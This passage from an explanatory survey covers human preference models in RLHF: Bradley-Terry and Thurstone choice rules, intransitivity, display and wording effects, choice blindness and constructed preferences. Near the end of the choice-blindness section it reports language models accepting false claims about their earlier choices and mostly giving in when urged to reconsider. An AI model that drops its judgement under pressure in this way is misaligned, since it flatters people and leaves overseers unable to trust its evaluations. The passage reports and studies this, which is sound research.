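The full rule has a separate covariance for every pair of clips, usually too many to estimate from a few hundred answers. Thurstone's simplest version, *Case V*, assumes that all impressions vary equally and independently. The denominator is then the same for every pair, and using it as the unit of fitness leaves $P(i \succ j)=\Phi(\mu_i-\mu_j)$. Bewley and Lecue start from the full rule but switch to Case V when they estimate the fitness of each trajectory.

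### Strengths and odds

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the more popular rule in 1952. Each item has a positive strength $v$, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the pair's total strength. Writing $v=e^{F}$, where $F$ is fitness, gives the logistic curve:

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(F_i-F_j)}}$$

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same rule from an axiom implying that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. The probability of choosing an option from a larger set is then its strength divided by the total strength of the set. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces how this became the standard model in robotics. Roboticists made strength the exponential of reward, applied the rule to whole trajectories and called it the *Boltzmann* model of noisily rational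 behaviour, after a formula of the same form in physics.

The Boltzmann model often includes a *rationality parameter* $\beta$, which multiplies the difference in fitness. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she nearly always picks the clip with the higher fitness. "Rational" here means only that her choices agree with her own scores. If $\beta$ is the same for every answer, the data can't determine it, because halving $\beta$ and doubling every reward doesn't change the predictions.

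For a fitness difference of 1, Case V gives the better clip an 84% chance of being chosen and the Bradley-Terry rule gives it 73%. Most of this gap comes from a difference in units. Multiplying the fitness difference by 1.7 before applying the logistic curve raises the Bradley-Terry probability to 85% and keeps the two curves within about one percentage point of each other everywhere. The rules also give similar predictions for chains of comparisons. If people pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they will pick A over C 88% of the time, and Case V predicts 89%.

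The rules differ more when one clip is much better than the other. For a difference of 4 on Thurstone's scale, Case V predicts that people will pick the worse clip about 3 times in 100,000, while the rescaled Bradley-Terry rule predicts about 110 times in 100,000. Real people probably make more mistakes than either rule predicts, if only because they sometimes press the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, so in their model the probability of choosing the worse clip never falls below 5%.

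### Why Bewley and Lecue gave up on Bradley-Terry

Bewley and Lecue first estimated the fitness of each trajectory with the Bradley-Terry rule, using two standard algorithms. Most estimates were close to 0, but a few were several orders of magnitude larger and dominated the step rewards. A single wrong label could also dramatically reorder the whole ranking, which is a serious problem when the labels come from people. Case V, fitted by least squares, gave evenly spread estimates and was less sensitive to wrong labels.

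The fitting methods are a more likely cause of this than the shape of the curve, since the two curves are so similar. Both Bradley-Terry algorithms normally estimate the strengths $v$ instead of their logarithms. Fitness values of 0, 2, 4 and 6 correspond to strengths of 1, 7, 55 and 403, so if Bewley and Lecue used the strengths directly, their estimates would have been skewed even for evenly spaced trajectories.

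The least-squares method also limited the difference in fitness that one answer could imply. Bewley and Lecue capped every label at a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.28 on Thurstone's scale. Maximum likelihood with uncapped labels has no such limit. If a trajectory has won all its comparisons, raising its fitness always improves the fit, and whether it has won them all can depend on one mistaken label.

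Bewley and colleagues later returned to Bradley-Terry and found that replacing Case V with it made little difference. This time they fitted the fitness values directly by gradient descent and held their overall spread constant. The earlier trouble is therefore a reason to be careful about fitting methods, but weak evidence about how people choose.

### Is it easier to compare than to rate?

Bewley and colleagues write that learning from comparisons has "a firm psychological basis". They say people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones and make them with less variance, partly because comparing doesn't require keeping an absolute scale in mind, which may shift over time.

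The works they cite for this are mainly about statistics and engineering. One is a textbook on rank correlation. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, by Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, presents an algorithm that finds an item someone likes in as few comparisons as possible. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), by Nils Wilde and colleagues, describes a study in which people wrote traffic rules for a mobile robot and then revised them through comparisons. Twenty interactions improved the rules substantially, but comparisons can be informative without being easier than ratings. The support for lower variance comes from medicine, where doctors often disagree about whether a patient has a disease but agree more about which of two patients has it worse.

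More direct evidence comes from *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), which reports experiments on various tasks. Single ratings were often significantly noisier than single comparisons. But a rating out of 100 can carry much more information than a choice between two items, and one can always turn a pair of ratings into a comparison. Comparisons therefore give better estimates only if they are sufficiently less noisy, which they were on some tasks but not others. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that comparisons avoid calibration problems, such as one rater being stricter than another, or the same rater becoming stricter during the day.

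Ratings and comparisons may also measure slightly different things. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) analyses six experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which some people compared items directly and others rated them. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and tested whether the two sets of answers had the same distribution. The evidence of a difference was stronger for the more subjective tasks, such as judging advertising taglines. The p-values behind this finding also depend on the amount of data, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the difference.

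All of this is a good reason to ask people for comparisons, but it is little evidence that their answers follow a logistic curve. Better evidence for a smooth curve comes from the psychophysical work that Thurstone was explaining, in which people make fewer errors as the difference between two stimuli grows.

### Similar clips

Under Bradley-Terry and Case V, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in fitness. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed that this is wrong even for simple perceptual judgements. People compared the sizes of geometric figures, and for the same difference in size they were more accurate when the figures had similar shapes.

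The same probably applies to robots. If two Hoppers move identically except that one leans a little, almost everyone will see which is better. If one hops steadily and the other moves faster by doing something like repeated somersaults, people may waver, even though on reflection they would care a lot about the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, 99% agreement corresponds to a lead of 4.6 and 60% agreement to a lead of 0.4. A reward function fitted to these answers would therefore exaggerate the importance of leaning and understate the difference between hopping and somersaulting.

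Thurstone's full rule can allow for this, because similar clips should make correlated impressions. Suppose each impression has a variance of 1 and the mean difference is 1. With uncorrelated impressions, people pick the better clip 76% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation cancels out and they pick it 99% of the time.

In Bewley and Lecue's version, the correlations are calculated from the time that each trajectory spends in each region of the state space, so the difference between two trajectories that divide their time similarly has a small variance. These variances also represent the program's uncertainty about the rewards, so they don't describe only the viewer. But Case V sets the variance of every difference to 1, which discards this information when fitness is estimated from the answers.

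Another approach is to ask better questions. The robot-learning method in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) compares candidate solutions by how badly each would perform if the other were right, and shows people the pair with the largest error ratio. The paper reports that people find these pairs easier to judge and give more reliable feedback. If so, the error rate depends on which pairs a program selects, and a single $\beta$ won't fit answers collected in different ways.

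### Going round in circles

Any rule that gives each clip one fixed score implies that if people usually pick A over B and B over C, they will usually pick A over C. Tversky published a counterexample in 1969. He asked students to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of \$5.00, and each later one raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, up to an 11/24 chance of \$4.00. He showed the chances on a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Several students tended to choose the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours but the better chance when they were far apart, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected these students in a preliminary session because they seemed likely to do this, so the experiment shows that such cycles can happen but not that they are common.

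Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most apparent cycles aren't evidence of intransitive preferences. Suppose a viewer's taste varies, and she ranks three clips A, B, C on a third of occasions, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but over many trials she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. Regenwetter and colleagues tested for patterns that no mixture of consistent rankings could produce, and found little evidence of them in earlier data or in their own version of Tversky's experiment.

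This is a better defense of the viewer than of the choice rule. The best Bradley-Terry fit to her answers gives all three clips the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, but the true figure is 67%. RLHF usually pools answers from many people, and three raters who each have a different fixed ranking could produce the same pattern.

### When there are more than two options

Luce's axiom is known to give implausible predictions when some options are near-duplicates. If someone is equally likely to go left or right around an obstacle, adding two more nearly identical paths on the right shouldn't make her much less likely to go left. The Boltzmann model treats the four paths as separate options and reduces the chance of left from 50% to 25%.

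Bobu and colleagues tested this with 77 people, who each chose a path across a small grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw three good paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23%. Bobu and colleagues' own model, LESS, divides each trajectory's strength by a measure of how many similar trajectories are available:

$$p(\xi)\ \propto\ \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi,\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}$$

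Here $s(\xi,\bar\xi)$ is the similarity between trajectories $\xi$ and $\bar\xi$. In this experiment, LESS predicted that the share going left would stay at 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, the second group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be from about 25% to 57%.

LESS matters most for learning from demonstrations, where a person chooses one trajectory from all the possible ones. With only two clips, similarity is symmetric, so the denominators are equal and LESS reduces to Bradley-Terry. It therefore doesn't explain Tversky and Russo's finding, even though both concern similarity. Duplicates and the *attraction effect* would become relevant if raters had to pick the best of several clips. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than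 B, makes people more likely to choose A, which Luce's axiom also rules out.

### Unreliable answers

Error rates also vary from one person to another. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, list earlier methods that vary $\beta$ by annotator, by expertise or by type of feedback. Their own method gives every label its own $\beta$. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice, and the program sets

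$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to a half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. The estimate depends on the answer as well as the question. Someone who avoids a trap that catches most people keeps a high $\beta$.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. They simulated annotators who preferred the wrong answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a language model trained with a fixed $\beta$ gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before this training. The model trained with a separate $\beta$ for each label gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time.

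Much of the improvement comes from the judge. Suppose three annotators prefer the wrong answer and one prefers the right one. The fitted reward will favour the right answer only if that one label has more than three times the $\beta$ of each of the others, so the judge has to recognise which answer is biased. Accordingly, for the types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed $\beta$, but for the four types where it did little better than guessing, accuracy rose by at most one point. This method works for probability puzzles because they have correct answers. If people disagree about which backflip looks better, there is no correct answer, and a judge that reduces the weight of some opinions may be imposing its own taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

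### Response times

How long someone takes to answer might reveal something that her choice doesn't. In the *drift diffusion* model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 for memory experiments, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold $a$ for one option or $-a$ for the other. If the evidence drifts towards the better option at an average rate $d$, and the noise has unit variance, then

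$$P(\text{better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2ad}}, \qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a}{d}\tanh(ad)$$

The choice probability is the logistic curve again if $d$ is proportional to the difference in fitness. The model therefore gives Bradley-Terry a psychological mechanism and also predicts decision times. With $a=1$, people choose the worse option 0.25% of the time when $d=3$ and 0.03% of the time when $d=4$. Detecting this difference would take thousands of answers. But the average decision time falls by a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.25, which is much easier to measure.

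However, a fast answer can also be careless. Horter and colleagues mention earlier work that used clicks and time spent to judge how reliable an answer is. A program that treats speed as a sign of strong preference will increase the fitness gap, while one that treats it as a sign of carelessness will give the answer less weight. In RLHF, the recorded time also includes watching the clips and perhaps taking unrelated breaks.

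### People who can't decide

A choice probability of 50% can mean that someone doesn't care or that she cares a great deal about both sides. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate these cases by assuming that a person has several priorities at once. Let $\omega_j$ be the weight of priority $j$, and let $\delta_j$ be how strongly it favours the first option (negative if it favours the other). Their model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

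$$s^{+}=\sum_j \omega_j\max(\delta_j,0), \qquad s^{-}=\sum_j \omega_j\max(-\delta_j,0)$$

A person is indifferent if both totals are tiny, and conflicted if both are large and nearly equal. Suppose a viewer cares equally about a delivery robot's speed and gentleness. When one robot is much faster and the other much gentler, both totals might be 0.4. When the robots are almost identical, both might be 0.01. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference $s^{+}-s^{-}$, which is zero in both cases. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which indecision has no effect on behaviour and each comparison is independent of the others.

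Some evidence suggests that indecision is common when the stakes are high. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. Choosing between clips of a walking robot is presumably less distressing.

In simulations, Flanigan and Si forced undecided people to answer. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer, and some favoured whichever candidate was more like themselves. The program's estimates of the priority weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Decisions based on these estimates were usually still good, losing 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, but the worst-case losses were 17% to 39%.

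Letting people report that they were undecided made the estimated weights much more accurate. In one setting with moderate indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale that runs up to 2, compared with 0.16 for simulated people who always answered and followed the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. Reports of indecision are informative because they show that the two sides are nearly balanced. Having people also say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

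The worst method, discarding the undecided answers, left an error of 0.34. Christiano and colleagues similarly dropped every pair that a rater found impossible to compare. But in the simulation, people reported their indecision honestly and the program chose the most informative questions. Real raters might use an "undecided" button to avoid thinking. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers related models for people who can't discern small differences or who have several conflicting utilities, so the statistical tools for using such answers already exist.

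Some priorities can't be expressed in a single comparison. Suppose a resident wants a delivery robot to spread its noisy night journeys fairly across a town's streets. Whether it should use her street tonight depends on where it went on other nights, which a pair of clips from tonight doesn't show. Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons can't even reveal that some of these priorities exist, and others can lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A different choice rule would not help the resident, because no score for tonight's journey alone expresses what she wants.

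## How the question and the display shape the judgement

The preference models described so far treat a person's answer as a noisy report of a judgement she has already formed. In these models, the judgement may be a sum, an average or a forecast, but it doesn't depend on the wording of the question or the display of the clips. Experiments on how people compare things suggest that both affect the judgement.

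### Side by side and on a loop

Bewley and Lecue point out that the display could affect a judgement. If a viewer watches one trajectory and then another, the first may set the standard for the second. This is a form of *anchoring*, where a judgement tends to stay close to whatever the person encountered first. Bewley and Lecue also expect the peak-end rule to apply to videos, because a video takes time to watch, while a line plot shows a whole trajectory at once.

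They showed their videos side by side, on an endless loop and with no time limit. They reasoned that this would prevent order effects, and hoped that letting people review every part many times would partly offset the peak-end effect. Their discussion doesn't include a measurement of whether it did. A simple way to test this would be to show the same pairs once to one group and on a loop to another, and see whether the final moments count for less in the second group.

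Some indirect evidence comes from Liersch and McKenzie's finding that the peak-end bias disappeared when people saw a series as a graph. Reducing the demands on memory seems to help, but a viewer of a loop still sees only one moment at a time, and a spectacular fall remains just as striking when replayed. A loop therefore probably weakens the influence of the ending more than that of the peak.

Showing clips side by side also lets their position on the screen influence the judgement. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

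Researchers can put each clip on a random side, but this doesn't completely remove the effect of position. If being on the right adds 1 to a clip's fitness, then under the logistic choice rule a clip with a true lead of 2 wins 95% of the time on the right and 73% of the time on the left. With random sides it wins 84% of the time, and fitting the rule to that rate without accounting for position gives a lead of only 1.7. Randomizing favours neither clip on average, but it makes people's preferences look weaker than they are.

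### What viewers miss

Viewers also overlook some of what a video shows. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can from one table to another. Afterwards the participants watched recordings of their screens and explained their choices. One had not noticed the can bumping into the table. Some wanted to know how hard the gripper pressed, which a video can't show, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

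Participants also worked out what they cared about during the session. One at first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, because it might then fail to pick the can up. He changed his mind after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. A program that pools all his answers will treat them as coming from one fitness function, although his standards changed. He may have always wanted the can to reach the other table, and learned only what the robot could do.

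Lyu and colleagues built an interface, FARPLS, to help with these problems. It begins with pairs that differ a lot, so that people see the range of possible behaviour early. Buttons let viewers replay important moments such as collisions, and charts show where a trajectory is unusual. The program occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then displays either praise for being consistent or a suggestion to rest.

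In a study of 42 people who each compared 105 pairs, those using FARPLS answered more consistently than those using a conventional side-by-side display. The FARPLS users took longer, but their mental workload was not significantly higher. The study tested FARPLS as a whole, so it doesn't show which part helped.

More consistent answers may not be more accurate about what people want. The charts highlight whichever feature is furthest from the average, which may not be the one a viewer cares about most. Someone who had never thought about the length of the can's path might start to consider it because a chart highlights it. Her answers would become more consistent, but partly because she had taken a criterion from the interface.

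### Fitting people to the model

Most researchers who work on preference models try to make the formula fit human judgement better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead choose a preference model in advance, then use the display, training or the wording of the question to encourage people to judge as the model assumes.

All but one of their experiments used a version of Knox and colleagues' delivery game, and participants again learned the rewards before comparing clips. The researchers checked whether the target model predicted people's answers better than it predicted a control group's, and whether reward functions fitted to those answers led to near-optimal policies more often.

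| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Answers closer to the target model? | Near-optimal policies more often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing each clip's score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, less often |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
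| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Rewording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Rewording, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

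In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw only the clips. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but their choices became more consistent with them. This method isn't practical for real RLHF, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that RLHF is meant to learn.

Training doesn't have this problem when people give their answers. Participants learned to calculate partial return or regret, studied a worked example and practised with feedback. They then compared 50 pairs of clips without seeing any scores. Both groups moved clearly towards their target model, but the question also differed between the groups, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

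However, when the program assumed partial return, it learned worse reward functions from the people who had learned to judge by partial return than from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problem. People can therefore follow a model closely and still not give the program the information it needs.

In practice, trainers would have to teach the method on one task and collect comparisons on another whose rewards nobody has written down. To imitate this, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then had them judge a task with different rewards, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. People trained on partial return kept using it, but the preferences of those trained on regret were no closer to the regret model than the control group's.

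Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue limited the effect of the regret training, since regret is harder to calculate. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. They also had less room to improve, because the regret model matched even untrained people's preferences better than the partial return model matched the preferences of people trained to use it. This is further evidence that partial return, the most common preference model in RLHF, is not how people naturally judge, at least in games like these.

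Rewording the question is the easiest intervention. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted people's preferences towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" shifted them towards regret, but not significantly.

The researchers also tried rewording the question in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that regret and change in expected return differ. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by change in expected return. The new wording didn't significantly increase judgements of that kind, but it did significantly shift people towards judging by regret. Wording therefore affects people's judgements in ways that are hard to predict.

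These experiments are small, apart from the one that displayed the scores. The significance tests compare individual answers, about 50 from each person. Answers from the same person are probably related, so 500 answers from ten people provide less evidence than 500 independent answers would. The judgement that one reward function was better than another comes from inspecting graphs, not from a statistical test. In the spaceship game, regret training improved the learned rewards without measurably changing people's answers, which is a reason for caution about both results.

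### Do trained answers still express what people want?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods try to change only how people compare clips, not what they want. Their first main reason is that any formula will leave some gap between predicted and actual judgements, which training people could narrow. Their second is that even a perfect description of how people judge might be inconvenient to learn from, so it could be worth asking them to judge in a way that reveals more.

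Different questions could also give complementary information. In the lottery example, partial return shows that winning is better than losing, and regret shows that buying a ticket was a mistake. A program that knew which question each answer belonged to could learn both facts.

Training people makes good sense when they would reject their own habits on reflection, as Baron and Hershey's participants did with outcome bias. Asking them about the quality of the decision might help them give the answer they would endorse. Similarly, a taxi passenger who cares about the whole ride but mostly remembers the last minute would benefit from a reminder to consider all of it.

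The case for such training is weaker when the formula leaves out something a person wants. Suppose a viewer thinks a robot should apologise only after bumping into someone. Researchers train her to give each step a fixed score and add up the scores. If the steps don't record whether a bump came first, she has to give every apology the same score. Her answers may then fit the additive model very well, but the agent will apologise either constantly or not at all. Without the training, her answers would have fitted the model badly, which might have alerted the researchers to the problem.

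The delivery experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers told the participants what to value. That let them check a learned reward function against the true one, but for a robot in someone's home they would have no known reward function to check against. They could instead train one agent on a person's ordinary answers and another on the answers she gives after she has been trained, then let her live with both without telling her which is which. But her judgement of the two would also depend on how the researchers asked for it.

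Whether it is acceptable to train annotators also depends on why they are being asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they supply information about a fact, such as whether a statement is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Under *authority*, they help decide how the system should behave, as representatives of a wider public.

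If annotators are extending the designers' standards, teaching them a formula is just part of explaining the job. If they are supplying evidence, training is useful insofar as it makes them more accurate. But if they have authority over the system's behaviour, designers who teach them how to weigh different considerations are influencing the decision the annotators are supposed to make.

In Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?" suggests the extension role, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" suggests the evidence role, and asking whether the system should be able to produce an answer at all suggests the authority role. A person could reasonably answer these questions differently about the same text, so it would be a mistake to pool the answers as reports of one preference.

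### Choice blindness

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, fewer than one would expect if they held a definite preference between the faces, and they often gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

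Wu repeated the experiment with replies from a language model. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies from a public RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. For each worker, four of these pages showed the reply the worker had rejected. The page didn't show the two replies together or label them A and B.

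Workers explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. One worker had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The reasons people wrote complicate the 9% figure. In 42 cases (21%) the reason matched the swapped reply, as in the Lucifer example. In 69 cases (34.5%) it matched the reply the person had originally chosen, so these people seem to have remembered their preference and paid little attention to the page. In the other 71 cases the reason was too vague to match to either reply ("Good response. I like it"). Language models did most of this sorting, though Wu reports checking it by hand.

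Some people may also have noticed the swaps without objecting, since a paid worker has little reason to object to what looks like a software error. Forty percent of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had objected to none of their own swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end.

More importantly, the swap took place after the person had chosen. In ordinary RLHF, the program would already have recorded the original choice, and normally nobody asks for a reason. The experiment therefore shows that people have a poor grasp of what they chose and why, but not that the choice was arbitrary. Testing that would require showing people the same pairs again later, which Wu leaves for future work.

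Wu also examined how unstable answers would affect a reward model by randomly reversing some of the labels before training. Reversing about 16% of them halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies for a small model; for a larger model, it took about 33%. The models' accuracy at predicting which reply people preferred fell much less. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

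This is roughly what random errors would produce. Suppose people prefer one reply 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry rule. Randomly reversing a fifth of the labels lowers the preference rate to 74% and the lead to about 1.05, but the better reply still scores higher. Random reversals therefore mainly waste data until they affect close to half the labels.

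Errors do more damage when they are concentrated on pairs with close scores. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two replies were closest in score, the reward signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Annotators are most likely to waver over close pairs, so Wu takes this as a warning about choice blindness. But the test reversed all of the closest labels, whereas an annotator who guessed would get about half of them right.

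When language models replace people, their judgements also depend on the question. Wu told 15 models, none of them recent, that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. But they could still see the reasons they had given, and when Wu removed these, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

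### Answers without a settled preference

Psychologists have long doubted that people already have a complete set of preferences before they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first gamble but put a higher price on the second. A common explanation is that naming a price makes people think about the amount of money, while choosing makes them think more about the chance of winning.

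This is called a *preference reversal*, and it is a problem for any model with a single fitness score. If fitness were a fixed quantity in the person's head, choosing and pricing would be two noisy ways of measuring it, and they would agree on average about which gamble was better. Slovic concluded in a 1995 article that people often *construct* preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. The man who changed his mind about fallen cans seems to have done something similar.

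Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this work to RLHF. They distinguish constructed preferences from *non-attitudes*, which are answers people give when they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. Ghafouri and colleagues add artefacts, such as answers that result from careless reading, and genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and across wordings. They argue that researchers should find out which kind of answers they have before deciding how to combine them.

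Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One person had rated the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people almost nothing to have a preference about. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because one can see the answer as balanced or as evasive.

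Of 44 such cases, they classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases because the ratings of identical material differed by at least 15 points, so the result doesn't mean that 57% of all labels reflect no opinion. In a broader set of 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, the ratings differed that much in about 20% of pairs.

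The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Three pairs of requests had the same meaning but different wording. A person's ratings of the two wordings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In one extreme case, a person rated a request for help with pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems at 100 and a rewording of it at 0.

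Ghafouri and colleagues also found that people who rated less consistently tended to see less harm. The more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They take this to mean inconsistency is a bias and not just noise. However, the scale stops at 100, so someone who gives nearly everything the maximum will look very consistent whether or not she has thought about it. Some of the relationship could therefore come from how people use the scale. If so, removing inconsistent raters would favour the strictest raters.

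One can reply that choice rules already allow for unstable answers. If someone prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley-Terry rule records a weak preference for A, which seems right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. Even pure guessing does limited harm in a comparison, because the program then gives the two replies similar scores, which is sensible if nobody cares which is better.

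The reply fails when answers vary for reasons unrelated to what people want. If a particular wording makes a dangerous request sound technical and therefore harmless, most raters will err in the same direction, and collecting more ratings will only make the program more confident in the error. To detect this, researchers have to vary the wording or the order and see whether the answers change. The common practice of collecting one answer per pair under one wording can't reveal it.

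Both datasets consist of numerical ratings, which are often noisier than comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and the same is likely true when people compare a robot that walks with one that falls over. Instability should matter more for close pairs, or for qualities such as helpfulness that people understand in different ways. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind, each may answer consistently, so repeating the question won't show that they are judging different things.

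### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

Raters in RLHF usually know that a machine will learn from their choices. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested whether knowing this changes how people behave. They used the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting a low offer costs that player money but also punishes the proposer for being unfair.

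Participants responded to proposals from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their responses would train an AI. The researchers ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each, according to WashU, their university. People who believed they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

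Treiman and colleagues conclude that developers are wrong to assume that human behaviour gives them unbiased training data. This conclusion is clearly right if the aim is to predict how people behave when they aren't training an AI. But RLHF usually aims to find out how people want the machine to behave. Someone who accepts an unfair offer because she needs the money may sincerely want an AI to insist on fairness. Her choices while training it would then express her wishes better than her ordinary behaviour does.

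The finding still complicates the preference models, because all of them assume that a person picks the clip she judges to be better. Someone trying to teach the agent may instead pick the clip she thinks will have the best effect on it. Suppose a robot has been falling over for an hour, and in one clip it takes a clumsy step before falling. She might choose that clip over one in which the robot stands still, to encourage walking, even though she would rather have a robot that stands still than one that falls. A program that treats her choice as a judgement of which clip is better will wrongly infer that she doesn't mind the fall.

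The participants in the ultimatum game were deciding about their own money, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to people comparing clips. WashU also reports that participants kept insisting on fairness after the researchers told them that their decisions were no longer training an AI. A person who spends weeks comparing a robot's movements may likewise finish with different preferences, partly because of the questions she answered.

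## What happens when the assumed model of judgement is wrong

Suppose a viewer values each step of a robot's behaviour at 0 if it is idle and 5 if it is good. She judges a three-step clip by the average of its highest value and its last value, but the program learning from her answers assumes that she adds up all three values. The program gives each idle step a score of $i$ and each good step a score of $g$.

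| Clip | Her score | The program's score |
|---|---|---|
| idle, idle, idle | 0 | $3i$ |
| good, idle, idle | 2.5 | $g+2i$ |
| good, good, idle | 2.5 | $2g+i$ |
| idle, idle, good | 5 | $g+2i$ |
| good, good, good | 5 | $3g$ |

She is indifferent between idle-idle-good and good-good-good. The program can match this only if $g+2i=3g$, which means $g=i$. But she prefers idle-idle-good to idle-idle-idle, which requires $g>i$. She also prefers idle-idle-good to good-idle-idle, but any unweighted sum gives these two clips the same value because they contain the same steps.

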